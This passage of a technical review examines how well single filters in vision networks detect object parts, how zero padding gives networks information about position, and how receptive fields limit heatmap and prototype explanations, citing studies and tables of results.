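The method first finds a threshold for each filter that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, counted over all positions in all pictures. It then enlarges the activation map to the size of the picture and marks every pixel above the threshold. Let M(k) be the pixels marked for filter k in a picture, and L(c) the pixels labelled with concept c. The score is

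IoU(k, c) = Σ |M(k) ∩ L(c)| / Σ |M(k) ∪ L(c)|

where |·| counts pixels and both sums run over the pictures that have labels of the relevant type. The filter takes the name of the concept with the highest score, and it counts as a detector if that score is above 0.04.

This threshold is low. If the filter marks 0.5% of all pixels and the concept also covers 0.5%, a score of 0.04 requires only about 8% of the marked pixels to lie on the concept. That is some 15 times more than chance would give, but the other 92% lie elsewhere. If the concept covers 5% of all pixels, the same score requires 42% of the marked pixels to lie on it. Even if all the marked pixels lay on this larger concept, the filter would score only 0.1, because it would cover only a tenth of the concept.

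*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the method partly because even the best examples that Bau and colleagues show score only about 0.3, and few filters in ResNet pass 0.04. The first point is weaker than it seems, since the fixed 0.5% threshold caps the score for any large concept. Another objection in the paper is that the overlap does not show whether the network uses the filter to recognise the concept. This objection applies to every score in this section.

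Bau and colleagues compared Network Dissection's names for filters with human descriptions, using an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. Raters confirmed a human description for 194 of the 256 filters in its last convolutional layer. They also accepted Network Dissection's name for 71% of these filters, compared with 91% for the human descriptions in a second round of rating. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the study, classes 114 of the 194 filters as objects and only 16 as parts, or about 6% of the layer.

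Bau and colleagues also ranked networks by how many different concepts their last convolutional layers detect. ResNet came first, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on scenes detected more concepts than networks trained on ImageNet, although the scene network had the lower part scores in Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues' study. The two results are compatible because scenes contain many whole objects, and Network Dissection counts whole objects as well as parts. A high rank is therefore not evidence that a network has many part-specific filters.

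### Are single filters the right unit?

All of these studies score filters one by one or pool the detections of several. They would miss a part that the network encodes as a pattern across many channels, in which no single channel stands out.

Bau and colleagues tested whether single filters match concepts better than random mixtures of filters do. They used a rotation to replace the 256 channels of the scene-trained AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of those channels. Later layers can reverse the rotation, so it loses no information and the network can classify just as well. But the mixtures detected 80% fewer concepts than the original channels. If concepts were equally easy to find in any mixture of channels, the number should have stayed about the same. Training therefore seems to align some concepts with individual channels.

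For some concepts, including heads, a random mixture of channels had a gallery that looked highly consistent, but Zhou and colleagues report that its overlap score over the whole dataset was lower than the best original channel's. A convincing gallery of heads therefore need not come from a direction that training has singled out.

A single filter can be better than a random mixture of filters and still be worse than a well-chosen mixture. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, argue that groups of filters encode parts. They collected the list of VGG-16's channel values at many cells in pictures of one kind of object, such as cars. They treated each list as a vector, scaled the vectors to the same length, and grouped similar ones into clusters. Each cluster serves as a detector that fires at a cell if the cell's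 vector is close enough to the cluster's centre. The main results come from the fourth of the network's five blocks, although the fifth gave similar results for cars.

For each part, Wang and colleagues compared the best cluster with the best single filter. They counted a detection as correct if it fell within 56 pixels of the annotated position, so the scores are not comparable with those for PASCAL-Part. On 35 labelled parts of cars, the clusters had a mean average precision of 0.53 and the single filters 0.36. For bicycles the figures were 0.83 and 0.75, and for aeroplanes 0.37 and 0.28. There were only 176 clusters for cars, compared with 512 filters, so the clusters' higher score was not due to having more candidates to choose from. Wang and colleagues also judged by eye that about 70% of the clusters had patches that looked alike, compared with about 30% of the filters.

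In a separate test on seven labelled points of cars, the clusters outperformed single filters only with the scaling. They scored 0.48 with it and 0.35 without it, while single filters scored 0.38. The ratios between the channels, which a single activation map cannot show, thus seem to carry more information about parts than the overall strength of the response does.

Clusters do not always correspond to a single part either. Most responded to between one and three labelled parts, often because the parts look alike, as the side and front windows of a car do. Some responded to background, such as the sky behind aeroplanes.

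The combinations found by the genetic algorithm are a weaker test of the same idea. A leg counts as found if any one filter in the combination fires on it, whereas a cluster requires many channels to have the right values at the same cell. The gain from 19.0 to 24.2 therefore shows that different filters cover different instances of a part, but it may underestimate how well the layer as a whole encodes parts. One filter may still be enough for some parts, as it was for people's heads.

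### Newer networks

Nobody appears to have repeated the study by Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues on ConvNeXt or another modern classifier, so there are no current equivalents of the 34 of 105 parts or the 7% of filters. These figures may not carry over, partly because the width of the layer matters. When Bau and colleagues tripled AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 channels, the number in ConvNeXt-Tiny, it detected many more concepts. Going to 1,024 or 2,048 channels added little. They also found that batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, made AlexNet's filters match concepts less well. The two changes had opposite effects, and neither result is specific to parts.

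Recent work has mostly moved from filters to other units. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence in Deep Vision Networks* (2025) applies Network Dissection to 512 learned directions (weighted mixtures of channels) in ResNet-18. Of these, 407 passed the threshold of 0.04 and together matched 269 different concepts. Only 11 of the concepts were parts, compared with 165 scenes and 66 objects, so choosing better directions does not by itself produce many part detectors.

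*Keeping Parts Honest* (November 2026) scores parts discovered in a vision transformer against the 15 labelled points of the bird dataset, using normalised mutual information. This measure is 0 if the discovered parts give no information about the labelled ones and 100 if the two match exactly. Looking for 16 parts directly scored 60.4, while finding coarse parts first and then dividing them scored 68.6.

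*AtomEx* (2026) sorts the image regions behind a transformer's classification into groups and compares the groups with part labels for beagles and school buses. The match was 12 to 17 times better than with randomly shifted labels. Groups that supported the class had 90 to 95% of their area on labelled parts, which covered only 43% and 56% of the pictures. But the groups did not match the parts one to one, and on beagles several groups covered the head.

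## Experiments on filters tied to a fixed image position

A filter applies the same weights at every position, but it can still respond to a particular position in the image because most networks pad the edges of their feature maps with zeros.

Take a row of five ones, which stands for a picture with no content, and a filter with weights (1, 1, 1), which adds each cell to its two neighbours. With one zero added at each end, the output is

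2, 3, 3, 3, 2

because the end cells have only two ones to add. Applying the filter again, with fresh zeros at the ends, gives

5, 8, 9, 8, 5

After the first layer the three inner cells are identical, but after the second the middle cell differs from its neighbours, because information about the border spreads inward by one cell per layer. If the network then subtracts 8 and sets negative values to zero, the result is 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, so it responds only at the centre of an empty picture. Asymmetric weights can also distinguish left from right. For example, a filter with weights (1, 1, 0) adds each cell to its left neighbour, giving 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 after one layer and 1, 3, 4, 4, 4 after two.

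Without padding, the five ones become 3, 3, 3 and then 9, with no trace of the border. But the output can still reveal the position of an object near the edge, as Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) point out in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*. Suppose the row contains a single one among zeros and the weights are (0, 0, 1), so each output cell copies the input cell to its right. A one in the last cell appears in the output. A one in the first cell would be copied to a position left of the output grid, so it is lost, and the largest value in the map is 0 instead of 1. This happens without padding and with one zero at each end. Two zeros at each end prevent it because the output grid then extends far enough to hold the copy.

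Position is particularly easy to detect in ConvNeXt. In its last stage, a 7 × 7 window moves over a 7 × 7 grid padded with three rows of zeros on every side. The window covers all 49 real cells at the centre, but only 16 real cells and 33 zeros in a corner. Each of the 49 positions has its own arrangement of zeros, so one layer could in principle distinguish all of them.

Padding can also be uneven. When a filter three cells wide moves two cells at a time across a grid 224 cells wide, it uses the zeros on the left but never reaches those on the right. *Mind the Pad* (2020) traces asymmetries in learned weights to this unevenness and finds that the unevenness can suppress the response to small objects in the affected areas.

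### Reading position out of frozen networks

Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, tested whether ordinary classifiers contain information about position. They froze a VGG-16 and a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, and trained only a small read-out, a single 3 × 3 convolution without padding, on activation maps from five stages of each network. The read-out had to produce the same target for every picture, such as a map whose values rise steadily from left to right. The target does not depend on the picture's content, so a good match requires information about position.

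On new photographs, the rank correlation between the output and the left-to-right target was 0.74 for VGG-16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152. A read-out that received the pictures directly scored 0.01. On plain black pictures, the scores were 0.75 for VGG-16 and 0.99 for ResNet-152, so the position information did not depend on picture content. In VGG-16, later layers contained more position information. The correlation was 0.10 for the first block alone, 0.61 for the fourth and 0.66 for the fifth, although the fourth and fifth blocks have the same number of channels.

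When Islam and colleagues removed the padding from VGG-16, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.38. They did not retrain the network, so some of the drop may have come from giving its layers inputs unlike those they were trained on.

The read-out uses all channels together and can build a position map from hundreds that each vary slightly across the frame, so these scores do not show that any one filter is position-specific. The training task also affects the correlation, which was 0.74 for the classifier and 0.98 for a VGG-16 trained to label every pixel, a task in which knowing the position helps.

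### How far from the border, and whether networks use it

Kayhan and van Gemert measured how far border effects reach. They placed photographs 56 pixels wide in the top-left or bottom-right corner of a black square, surrounded the square with a black border of varying width, and tested whether networks could identify which corner held the photograph. A ResNet-18 could still do this with a 128-pixel border. In a standard 224 × 224 image, no pixel is more than 112 pixels from the nearest edge, so the effect can cover the whole image. BagNet-33, whose receptive field is 33 pixels wide, succeeded only near the border.

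Networks trained from scratch on this task handled the widest borders, followed by those with frozen ImageNet filters and then those with frozen random filters. Ordinary training on photographs therefore seems to produce filters that carry information about position further than random filters do.

In a second experiment, Kayhan and van Gemert tested whether a network relies on position when the task does not require it. Each picture showed a red and a green block on black, and the network had to classify which block was on the left. In training, both blocks were near the top when red was on the left and near the bottom when green was on the left. They then tested the networks on new pictures that followed this pattern and on pictures with the top and bottom positions swapped.

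| Padding | Accuracy, same heights | Accuracy, heights swapped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zeros, usual width | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Circular (values from the opposite edge) | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Zeros, double width | 89.7% | 89.7% |

With the usual zero padding, the network mostly learned "top" and "bottom" instead of the order of the colours. Without padding, it relied almost entirely on height, presumably because responses near an edge can fall outside the grid.

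Double-width padding removed the effect here, but the pictures were black, so the added zeros matched the background. In an ordinary photograph, a wider band of zeros would still mark the border. Islam and colleagues' 2020 study supports this. Adding one row of zeros to the read-out itself raised its correlation from 0.01 to 0.27, and adding two rows raised it to 0.40.

### Comparing kinds of padding

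In *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) trained a small five-layer classifier separately with each kind of padding, a fairer test than removing padding from a finished network. They then froze each classifier and read position from its last layer. The correlation with the left-to-right target was 0.41 with zeros, 0.30 with circular padding, 0.22 with repeated edge values, 0.21 with reflected ones and 0.20 without padding. Zeros provided the most position information, but some remained without padding. Circular padding may have come second because opposite edges of a photograph rarely match, which leaves a visible seam.

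The unpadded network came last here but relied most on position in the red and green task. The read-out tests whether the position of every cell can be recovered, including cells in empty areas, whereas in that task the response to a coloured block only has to weaken near an edge.

*StyleID++* (2026) reports the same distinction between zeros and other padding values in SDXL, an image generator. Padding with reflected or repeated edge values instead of zeros reduced a measure of position information to about a fifth. The paper attributes the difference to the constant value at the border rather than to padding itself.

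A black background can partly take the place of zero padding, because black pixels are zeros. In another experiment, Islam and colleagues placed small pictures from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes of object, on a 13 × 13 grid and trained networks to name the object. On a white background, accuracy was 79.7% with zero padding and 24.9% without. On a black background, it was 81.7% with padding and 78.8% without. Experiments that paste objects onto black therefore cannot cleanly isolate the effect of padding.

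Position information was not always useful. Zero padding slightly helped a network label street scenes near the edges of the frame, but a ResNet-50 recognised ground textures better when padded with reflected values (85.0%) than with zeros (81.7%). A texture looks much the same wherever it appears, so position helps little in identifying it.

### Position after global average pooling

Global average pooling discards where each activation occurs within its map, but the pooled output can still encode an object's position if different channels respond to different places. Suppose one channel responds to an object only on the left and another only on the right. Their means are then (1, 0) for an object on the left and (0, 1) for the same object on the right.

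Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, tested this with CIFAR-10 pictures placed in one cell of an otherwise black grid. Their first network, GAPNet, is a ResNet-18 whose last convolutional layer has one channel for each possible answer. Average pooling turns each channel into a score. The second, PermuteNet, keeps the usual linear layer after pooling but randomly shuffles the channels before that layer. The test makes sense only if the order keeps changing, since the linear layer could learn a fixed order. PermuteNet can then use the channels' values but not which channel each value came from.

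The researchers trained both networks to report the cell and, separately, to name the object. The table gives the results with zero padding.

| Grid | Location by guessing | Location, GAPNet | Location, PermuteNet | Object, GAPNet | Object, PermuteNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 11.1% | 100% | 78.8% | 82.6% | 73.6% |
| 5 × 5 | 4.0% | 100% | 37.8% | 82.4% | 72.2% |
| 7 × 7 | 2.0% | 100% | 21.4% | 82.1% | 69.9% |

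GAPNet's perfect scores show that information about position can remain after pooling. The scores were the same with reflected or repeated edge values as padding, although on a black background these values are often zeros too.

Islam and colleagues conclude that predicting location depends mainly on the order of the channels, while identifying the object largely does not. The second claim is weaker than it appears, because there were always ten kinds of object but up to 49 locations, and unlabelled values can distinguish ten answers more easily than 49. On the 3 × 3 grid, where the numbers of answers are similar, PermuteNet did better on location than on objects, although its accuracy on location had fallen further below GAPNet's. The networks also trained for 100 rounds on objects and only 20 on location. In addition, PermuteNet learned its filters for use with shuffled channels. Shuffling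 the channels of an ImageNet classifier after training would ruin its predictions, because each class weight applies to a particular channel.

GAPNet was trained to report location, but an ordinary classifier is not. To see what an ordinary classifier retains, Islam and colleagues froze a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and trained only a new last layer to report the cell. This network could recover location, but a version with shuffled channels could not. The final channels of an ordinary classifier therefore contain position information after pooling. Because the last layer was replaced, the experiment doesn't show whether the original class weights use that information.

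### Finding the channels for one side of the picture

To find individual channels that depend on position, Islam and colleagues compared each picture with its mirror image. Let F(k, i) be the mean of channel k for picture i, and F(k, i′) its mean for the mirrored picture. They ranked channels by the average size of the difference, ignoring its sign:

average over i of |F(k, i) − F(k, i′)|

For channels specific to the left, they used street scenes in which all pedestrians were in the left half and kept the sign:

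average over i of [F(k, i) − F(k, i′)]

A high value means the channel responds more strongly when the pedestrians are on the left. Pictures with pedestrians only on the right are used to identify the channels for that side.

The network was DeepLabv3, which labels every pixel of a street scene and had 2,048 channels at this point in the network. Setting the ten highest-ranked left channels to zero lowered its score on the left half of the pictures by 0.6 points, compared with 0.08 for ten right channels. Removing the top 100 channels from the unsigned ranking lowered the overall score from 74.0 to 71.9, while removing 100 random channels lowered it to 73.4. The ranking therefore identifies channels that matter somewhat more on one side than the other. A classifier may have fewer such channels, since it only has to name what is in the picture.

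Mirroring a picture reverses the direction a car faces as well as changing its position, so a channel for left-facing cars would rank highly even if it responded equally well everywhere in the frame. Islam and colleagues repeated the ranking with mirrored filters, but this cannot rule out the problem. Mirroring both the picture and the filters only mirrors the activation maps and leaves their means almost unchanged, so the control compares nearly the same numbers as before. Shifting the pictures would be a better test, because it doesn't change which way things face.

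### Separating padding from framing

Padding gives a network information about position, but training encourages the network to use it only if it helps predict the answer. Position helped in the red and green task, but it does not help in an exercise from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). In the exercise, a small padded network learns to tell plus signs from circles near the centre of the picture and then has to classify shapes near the corners. Both shapes appear in the same area during training, so position cannot help tell them apart. A network that has learned the shapes themselves should also classify them correctly near the corners.

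In real photographs, the position of something in the frame is often a clue to what it is. Sofas tend to appear at the bottom and sky at the top. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, found that most objects in ImageNet lie near the centre and few lie in a corner. Cropping pictures to the object, as the studies with part labels did, makes positions more regular. For example, the heads of standing animals end up at similar heights.

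A filter that detects sky will therefore respond mostly at the top of the frame, even if it would respond equally well to sky anywhere else. Averaging its activation map over thousands of photographs cannot distinguish it from a filter that responds to the top border. Two tests together can:

1. Run plain and random-noise pictures through the network. They contain no sky or heads, so if the filter consistently responds more strongly in one place, the cause lies in the network, most likely in its padding.
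2. Place the same object at every position on a plain background, which extends the shift test described earlier to the whole frame. If framing alone explains the pattern, the response follows the object with roughly constant strength.

The first test alone would miss a filter that responds only to a head near the top of the image, since an empty picture might not activate it. The second needs backgrounds of several colours because of the effect of black. The shifts should be whole cells of the final grid, which are multiples of 32 pixels in ConvNeXt-Tiny. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) found that VGG-based networks remain sensitive to shifts even with global average pooling, and that this sensitivity follows a periodic pattern. It attributes this to the pooling steps between layers, so a changed response after a small shift need not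 mean that a filter is tied to a fixed position.

If a filter passes the test for position specificity, retraining the network with another kind of padding would show whether the zero padding was responsible. Changing the padding without retraining is quicker but, as with VGG-16, also gives the later layers values that did not occur in training.

### Accuracy away from the centre

Classifiers do somewhat worse when an object is away from the centre of the image. Fatima and colleagues cut objects out of ImageNet pictures, filled the gaps with plausible background, and pasted the objects back at the centre or in the top-right corner. Size affected accuracy much more than position did. A ResNet-50 correctly classified 38.6% of objects 56 pixels wide at the centre and 32.5% in the corner. For objects 112 pixels wide, the figures were 65.9% and 64.2%.

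*AIM* (2025) reports that ConvNeXt-Tiny also lost accuracy on birds at the edge of the picture, but some of these birds were only partly visible, which could explain the loss.

Lower accuracy on off-centre objects also does not show that a network has position-specific filters. Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* that CLIP-type models recognised objects of equal size less well off-centre on a 7 × 7 grid. In the transformers they examined more closely, the vectors for individual patches still contained information about the off-centre objects, but the models lost it by giving the centre too much weight when they combined the patches into one vector. A convolutional classifier with global average pooling gives every cell the same weight, so a drop in its accuracy would need a different explanation, such as padding replacing some of the surroundings of objects in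 a corner.

### Position channels in newer networks

The clearest examples of single channels that track position come from vision transformers. In *What DINO saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) tested how well each channel of the final patch vectors in several models predicted a patch's position in the frame. They used 100 microscope pictures of materials that look much the same throughout, to avoid regularities in how pictures are framed.

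In DINOv2, a model trained without labels, a few channels formed almost pure diagonal or radial gradients regardless of the image. A linear formula using all channels explained 86% of the variance in patch coordinates for a small DINOv2 and 97% for its successor, DINOv3. It explained only 7% for a transformer trained to classify ImageNet, and on random noise it did no better than always predicting the average position.

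Even in DINOv2, setting the four most positional channels to zero reduced the explained variance only from 86% to 84%, so other channels must carry much of the same information. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) finds that position takes up roughly two dimensions in DINOv2's final layers, but these dimensions can be mixtures of many channels.

Unlike convolutional networks, transformers receive explicit position information, either as a code added to each patch or as part of the comparisons between patches, so these figures do not carry over to ConvNeXt. The ImageNet transformer's low score is still consistent with the VGG-16 comparison, in which the classifier also contained less position information than the network trained to label every pixel. Pawlowsky and colleagues found a high score of 77% for SAM, a transformer that outlines objects, but they note that its earlier training without labels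 could be the cause.

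## How closely an activation marks the pixels behind it

Researchers usually show an activation map as a heatmap laid over the picture. A 7 × 7 map has 49 activations and a 224 × 224 picture has 50,176 pixels, so they enlarge the map by interpolation. Each activation is placed at the centre of its 32 × 32 square, and the pixels between centres get intermediate values. Halfway between a cell with activation 4 and a neighbour with activation 0, linear interpolation gives 2, although the network never computed that value.

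Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) describe in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* how ProtoPNet uses such a heatmap to point to a part. ProtoPNet scores how similar each cell is to a prototype, enlarges the map of scores with a smoother kind of interpolation, and draws a box around the highest 5% of the values. Carmichael and colleagues object that the fine detail leads non-experts to believe the method has estimated the importance of every pixel.

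They also object that enlarging a map assumes each cell's position matches its location in the image. Suppose a network swapped the rows and columns of its final grid just before global average pooling. Each map's mean and the class scores would stay the same, but a response to a head in the top-right corner of the image would appear in the bottom-left corner of the heatmap. Ordinary convolutional networks have no such step, and their cells keep the spatial order of the image. In practice, the bigger problem is that a cell's value depends on a much larger area of the image than the square it covers in the heatmap.

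### How far the influence spreads

An activation's receptive field contains every pixel that can affect it, but pixels near the middle have more influence. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) explains how to measure this influence in a trained network by computing how strongly each pixel affects the central cell of the final grid, then averaging over many images.

*Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) reports such a measurement for VGG-16, in which the influence closely followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 32 pixels. If the curve is equally wide in both directions, a 32 × 32 square at its centre contains only about 15% of the influence. A circle containing half of the influence would be about 75 pixels across, and a circle containing 90% would be about 136 pixels across. The paper uses the curve to enlarge activation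 maps, so that each cell's value spreads over the area that typically affects it.

Theory does not guarantee such a good fit. Luo and colleagues derived the bell curve for networks in which all layers share the same weights, and they left negative weights to future work. The measured curve is also an average, so a single activation in one picture may depend mainly on something far from the centre.

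Some filters respond to parts that are regularly offset from the centre of the receptive field. For example, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues show AlexNet filters that respond when a part lies towards the bottom of the receptive field. A heatmap would still put the bright spot at the centre of the cell.

The raw receptive field marks a part poorly. The best single filters had an average detection score of only 6.1 with that field as the detection box, compared with 19.0 after the regressor had fitted the boxes.

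Much of this gap probably comes from the size of the box. A field of 195 × 195 pixels can reach the required overlap of 0.4 only if the part covers at least 0.4 of the field, or about 123 × 123 pixels. A filter that fired on every cat's ear and on nothing else would score zero if the ears were smaller than that. As expected, the raw fields detected only large parts, such as the torsos of birds and cows, while the fitted boxes also found cats' ears, cows' muzzles and people's hair. The activations contain usable information about where small parts are, but extracting it requires learning the offset and size from labelled examples, a correction that ordinary heatmaps lack.

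The score of 19.0 also overstates how well the filters locate parts, because the regressor can place boxes on large parts with little information from the filter. The first-layer filters that did well on horse torsos scored zero without the regressor, since their receptive fields are tiny.

### Altering the pixels outside the box

Distant pixels can affect a cell that has a wide receptive field, but the effect may not be noticeable. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* by trying to suppress a prototype's response without changing the area that the explanation highlights.

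For each test picture in the bird dataset CUB-200-2011, they took the prototype with the strongest response, enlarged its similarity map and drew the smallest rectangle that contained all values above the 90th percentile. They left the pixels inside the rectangle unchanged. They altered the rest in 40 small steps, using the network's gradients to find the changes that would most reduce the prototype's highest similarity. They then computed four measures:

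- Activation change is the percentage by which the prototype's highest similarity falls.
- Location change is 1 minus the intersection over union of the old and new rectangles, as a percentage.
- Rank change is the increase in the number of prototypes from other classes that respond more strongly than this one.
- Accuracy change is the loss of classification accuracy in percentage points.

Of the four measures, activation change is the clearest test of whether each cell depends only on nearby pixels. If each cell did, altering pixels outside the rectangle could not lower the peak inside it. The other three measures could still change, because the rectangle depends on values across the whole map, and the altered pixels may lie under other prototypes' best matches.

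Sacha and colleagues tested ProtoPNet and three related models, all built on ResNet-34. TesNet compares cells with prototypes differently, ProtoPool shares prototypes between classes, and ProtoTree arranges prototypes in a decision tree. Each entry in the table gives the original model's result, then the result with the compensation described below.

| Model | Activation change (%) | Location change (%) | Rank change | Accuracy lost (points) | Accuracy on unaltered pictures (%) |
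|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7 → 1.7 | 24.0 → 8.5 | 13.5 → 1.6 | 8.2 → 2.5 | 76.4 → 76.5 |
| TesNet | 3.4 → 0.1 | 16.0 → 9.0 | 2.9 → 0.4 | 5.8 → 1.9 | 81.6 → 82.6 |
| ProtoPool | 11.2 → 8.4 | 31.8 → 30.0 | 4.5 → 4.1 | 4.8 → 3.8 | 80.8 → 81.2 |
| ProtoTree | 6.5 → 1.7 | 27.7 → 20.7 | 12.7 → 6.2 | 12.1 → 4.9 | 82.5 → 82.9 |

In the original ProtoPNet, changing pixels outside the rectangle could reduce the response that the explanation attributes to the inside by almost a quarter. ProtoTree's responses fell much less, but it lost the most accuracy. Its rank change was similar to ProtoPNet's but is more serious, because Carmichael and colleagues list only 202 prototypes for ProtoTree on this dataset, compared with 2,000 for ProtoPNet.

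TesNet was the most robust as measured by activation change. Removing the special terms from its training objective made little difference, so Sacha and colleagues suspect that its robustness comes from its similarity function, which projects a cell's vector onto the prototype instead of measuring the distance between them. ProtoPNet's activation change was only 7.0% when its backbone was VGG-16 instead of ResNet-34, which is consistent with VGG-16's smaller receptive field.

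These alterations are a worst case found by deliberate search. They show how much the pixels outside the rectangle can influence the response, but ordinary background changes may well have less effect.

### How well the compensation works

The compensation combines an extra training penalty with masking augmentation. For the penalty, the network processes each picture twice, the second time with everything outside a prototype's active area masked. The penalty grows with the difference between the two similarity maps, and computing it lengthens training by about 40%. In half of the training pictures, the augmentation covers one to six random rectangles with grey or noise.

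On birds, masking augmentation alone produced most of the improvement, lowering ProtoPNet's activation change from 23.7% to 5.0% and raising its accuracy on unaltered pictures to 78.6%. The best version of TesNet did not use the penalty.

The results for ProtoPNet on Stanford Cars, a dataset of car models, were quite different. Masking augmentation alone only reduced the activation change from 28.4% to 28.3%. Adding the penalty at its highest weight lowered it to 1.3%. The accuracy lost to the alterations fell from 10.0 to 1.4 points. So it is unclear which part of the compensation a new dataset would need.

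The compensation hardly helped ProtoPool. The table may also overstate the method's benefit somewhat, since Sacha and colleagues trained nine compensated versions of each model and picked the best by the same test scores. Still, the improvement for ProtoPNet is much too large for this choice to explain.

### Shrinking the receptive field

Carmichael and colleagues instead limit which pixels can affect a cell. Their first step is an exact calculation of every cell's receptive field:

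1. Each input pixel starts with a field that contains only itself.
2. The algorithm goes through the network's operations in order. For each output cell, it collects the fields of all the cells that the operation reads.
3. It merges overlapping regions where it can, to save time and memory.

Unlike the earlier formula, this works for networks with branching paths and accounts for the picture's edges. The mean receptive field is the share of the picture's pixels in a cell's field, averaged over all cells.

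For most backbones that earlier prototype studies had evaluated, the receptive field of a final-layer cell covered 100% of the picture on average. The smallest mean was about 70%, for VGG-19, and it was below 100% only because some fields extend past the picture's edges. By the formula, VGG-19's final cells have a field 268 pixels wide, which is wider than the 224-pixel picture. The central cell can depend on every pixel, while a corner cell's field covers about 150 pixels of the picture in each direction, or 45% of its area. A small box around a prototype's best match therefore leaves out most of the pixels that could have contributed to the match.

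The redesigned network, PixPNet, uses only the earlier layers of a standard classifier, where receptive fields are smaller. Its heatmaps apply each similarity score to the whole receptive field of its cell instead of interpolating, with more weight towards the centre. Where fields overlap, the pixel gets the highest value. In the last step, PixPNet adds up the scores of a class's ten prototypes, so an explanation has 10 elements instead of the 4,000 in ProtoPNet, which also weighs the prototypes of every other class.

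Carmichael and colleagues compared the two kinds of heatmap by starting from an image of random noise and restoring the original pixels in order of their heatmap values. If a heatmap is good, the prototype's similarity score should return to its original value early. The table gives results for five versions of PixPNet on the bird dataset.

| Backbone, cut after | Mean receptive field | Accuracy | Pixels needed, interpolation | Pixels needed, new heatmap |
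|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, fourth pooling step | 8.3% | 72.9% | 30.5% | 11.2% |
| VGG-13, fourth pooling step | 9.7% | 75.3% | 84.1% | 13.0% |
| VGG-16, fourth pooling step | 15.7% | 76.4% | 35.5% | 7.0% |
| VGG-13, fifth pooling step | 33.5% | 78.1% | 99.2% | 29.5% |
| VGG-19, fifth pooling step | 70.4% | 80.1% | 92.9% | 43.4% |

The new heatmaps needed far fewer pixels for full recovery, but that is a strict test. Interpolation may rank a few influential pixels near the edge of a receptive field very low, because it takes their values from other cells. The difference is smaller when measured by how much similarity returns during recovery. For VGG-13 cut after the fourth pooling step, this measure was 0.97 for the new heatmap and 0.88 for interpolation, where 1 roughly means immediate recovery.

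PixPNet is less accurate with smaller fields. Reducing the mean field from 70.4% of the picture to 9.7% lowered accuracy on birds by 4.8 points. On Stanford Cars, reducing it from 70.4% to 15.8% lowered accuracy from 86.4% to 80.1%. Carmichael and colleagues describe PixPNet as competitive with ProtoPNet, which reached 80.2% on birds. The comparison favors ProtoPNet in one respect, because its figure comes from pictures cropped to the bird, and PixPNet in another, because it matches that figure only with the larger fields. A cell that can depend on 70% of the picture does not isolate a part, even if its heatmap shows that area accurately. The VGG-13 version with a mean field of 9.7% comes much closer to isolating one, since each field is 76 pixels wide.

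### Large kernels and maps that cover the whole object

ConvNeXt is one of a group of newer networks with wider filters and larger receptive fields. In *CAM Back Again*, Yasuki and Taki (2024) compared class activation maps from ConvNeXt (filters 7 cells wide), RepLKNet (up to 31) and SLaK (more than 50). They trained the networks to classify images in the bird dataset and scored how often a box drawn around the bright area of the map matched the annotated box around the bird.

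The best RepLKNet scored 91.0, compared with 73.2 for class activation maps from an older ResNet. RepLKNet and ConvNeXt tended to highlight the whole bird, while SLaK highlighted only a part of it.

The size of the area that influences a cell does not explain this difference. That area was generally smallest for ConvNeXt and largest for RepLKNet, with SLaK in between, although SLaK has the widest filters. Within the RepLKNet group, the highest-scoring models tended to have smaller areas of influence. Yasuki and Taki attribute the maps' coverage mainly to the architecture, because the networks' activation maps already differed before training.

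A map that covers the whole bird is more useful for drawing a box around it than for finding a part. Yasuki and Taki used principal component analysis to find the strongest pattern shared by the channels of the final layer. In ConvNeXt and RepLKNet, this pattern accounted for more than half of the variation, and in ConvNeXt it covered an area somewhat larger than the bird. A bright spot in a single ConvNeXt channel may therefore partly reflect the presence of an object, whatever part the channel responds to most strongly.

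A channel that is active on the bird may not raise the score for the bird's class. For ConvNeXt, maps made only from channels with positive class weights had a localisation score of 67.3, and those made only from channels with negative weights scored 66.6. The channels that lower the class score were active in much the same places as those that raise it. For RepLKNet, the two scores differed much more, at 79.0 and 30.9.

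### Evidence that remains after a part is masked

If an explanation attributes a certain amount of a class score to a beak, masking the beak should remove most of that amount. *Keeping Parts Honest* tests this for vision transformers. A single transformer layer can pass information between any two patches, so the vector at the beak's position may contain evidence from the wing or the background.

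Let e(n; x) be the evidence that a model credits to region n in picture x. The study defines two measures:

retained evidence = Σₙ |e(n; x without region n)| / Σₙ |e(n; x)|

cross-part conflation = Σₙ |e(n; only region n of x) − e(n; x)| / Σₙ |e(n; x)|

Retained evidence is the percentage of a region's evidence that remains after its pixels are masked. Conflation is the percentage by which the region's evidence changes when all other regions are masked. If a beak contributes 10 points in the full image, 8 when the beak is masked and 6 when only the beak is visible, its retained evidence is 80% and its conflation is 40%.

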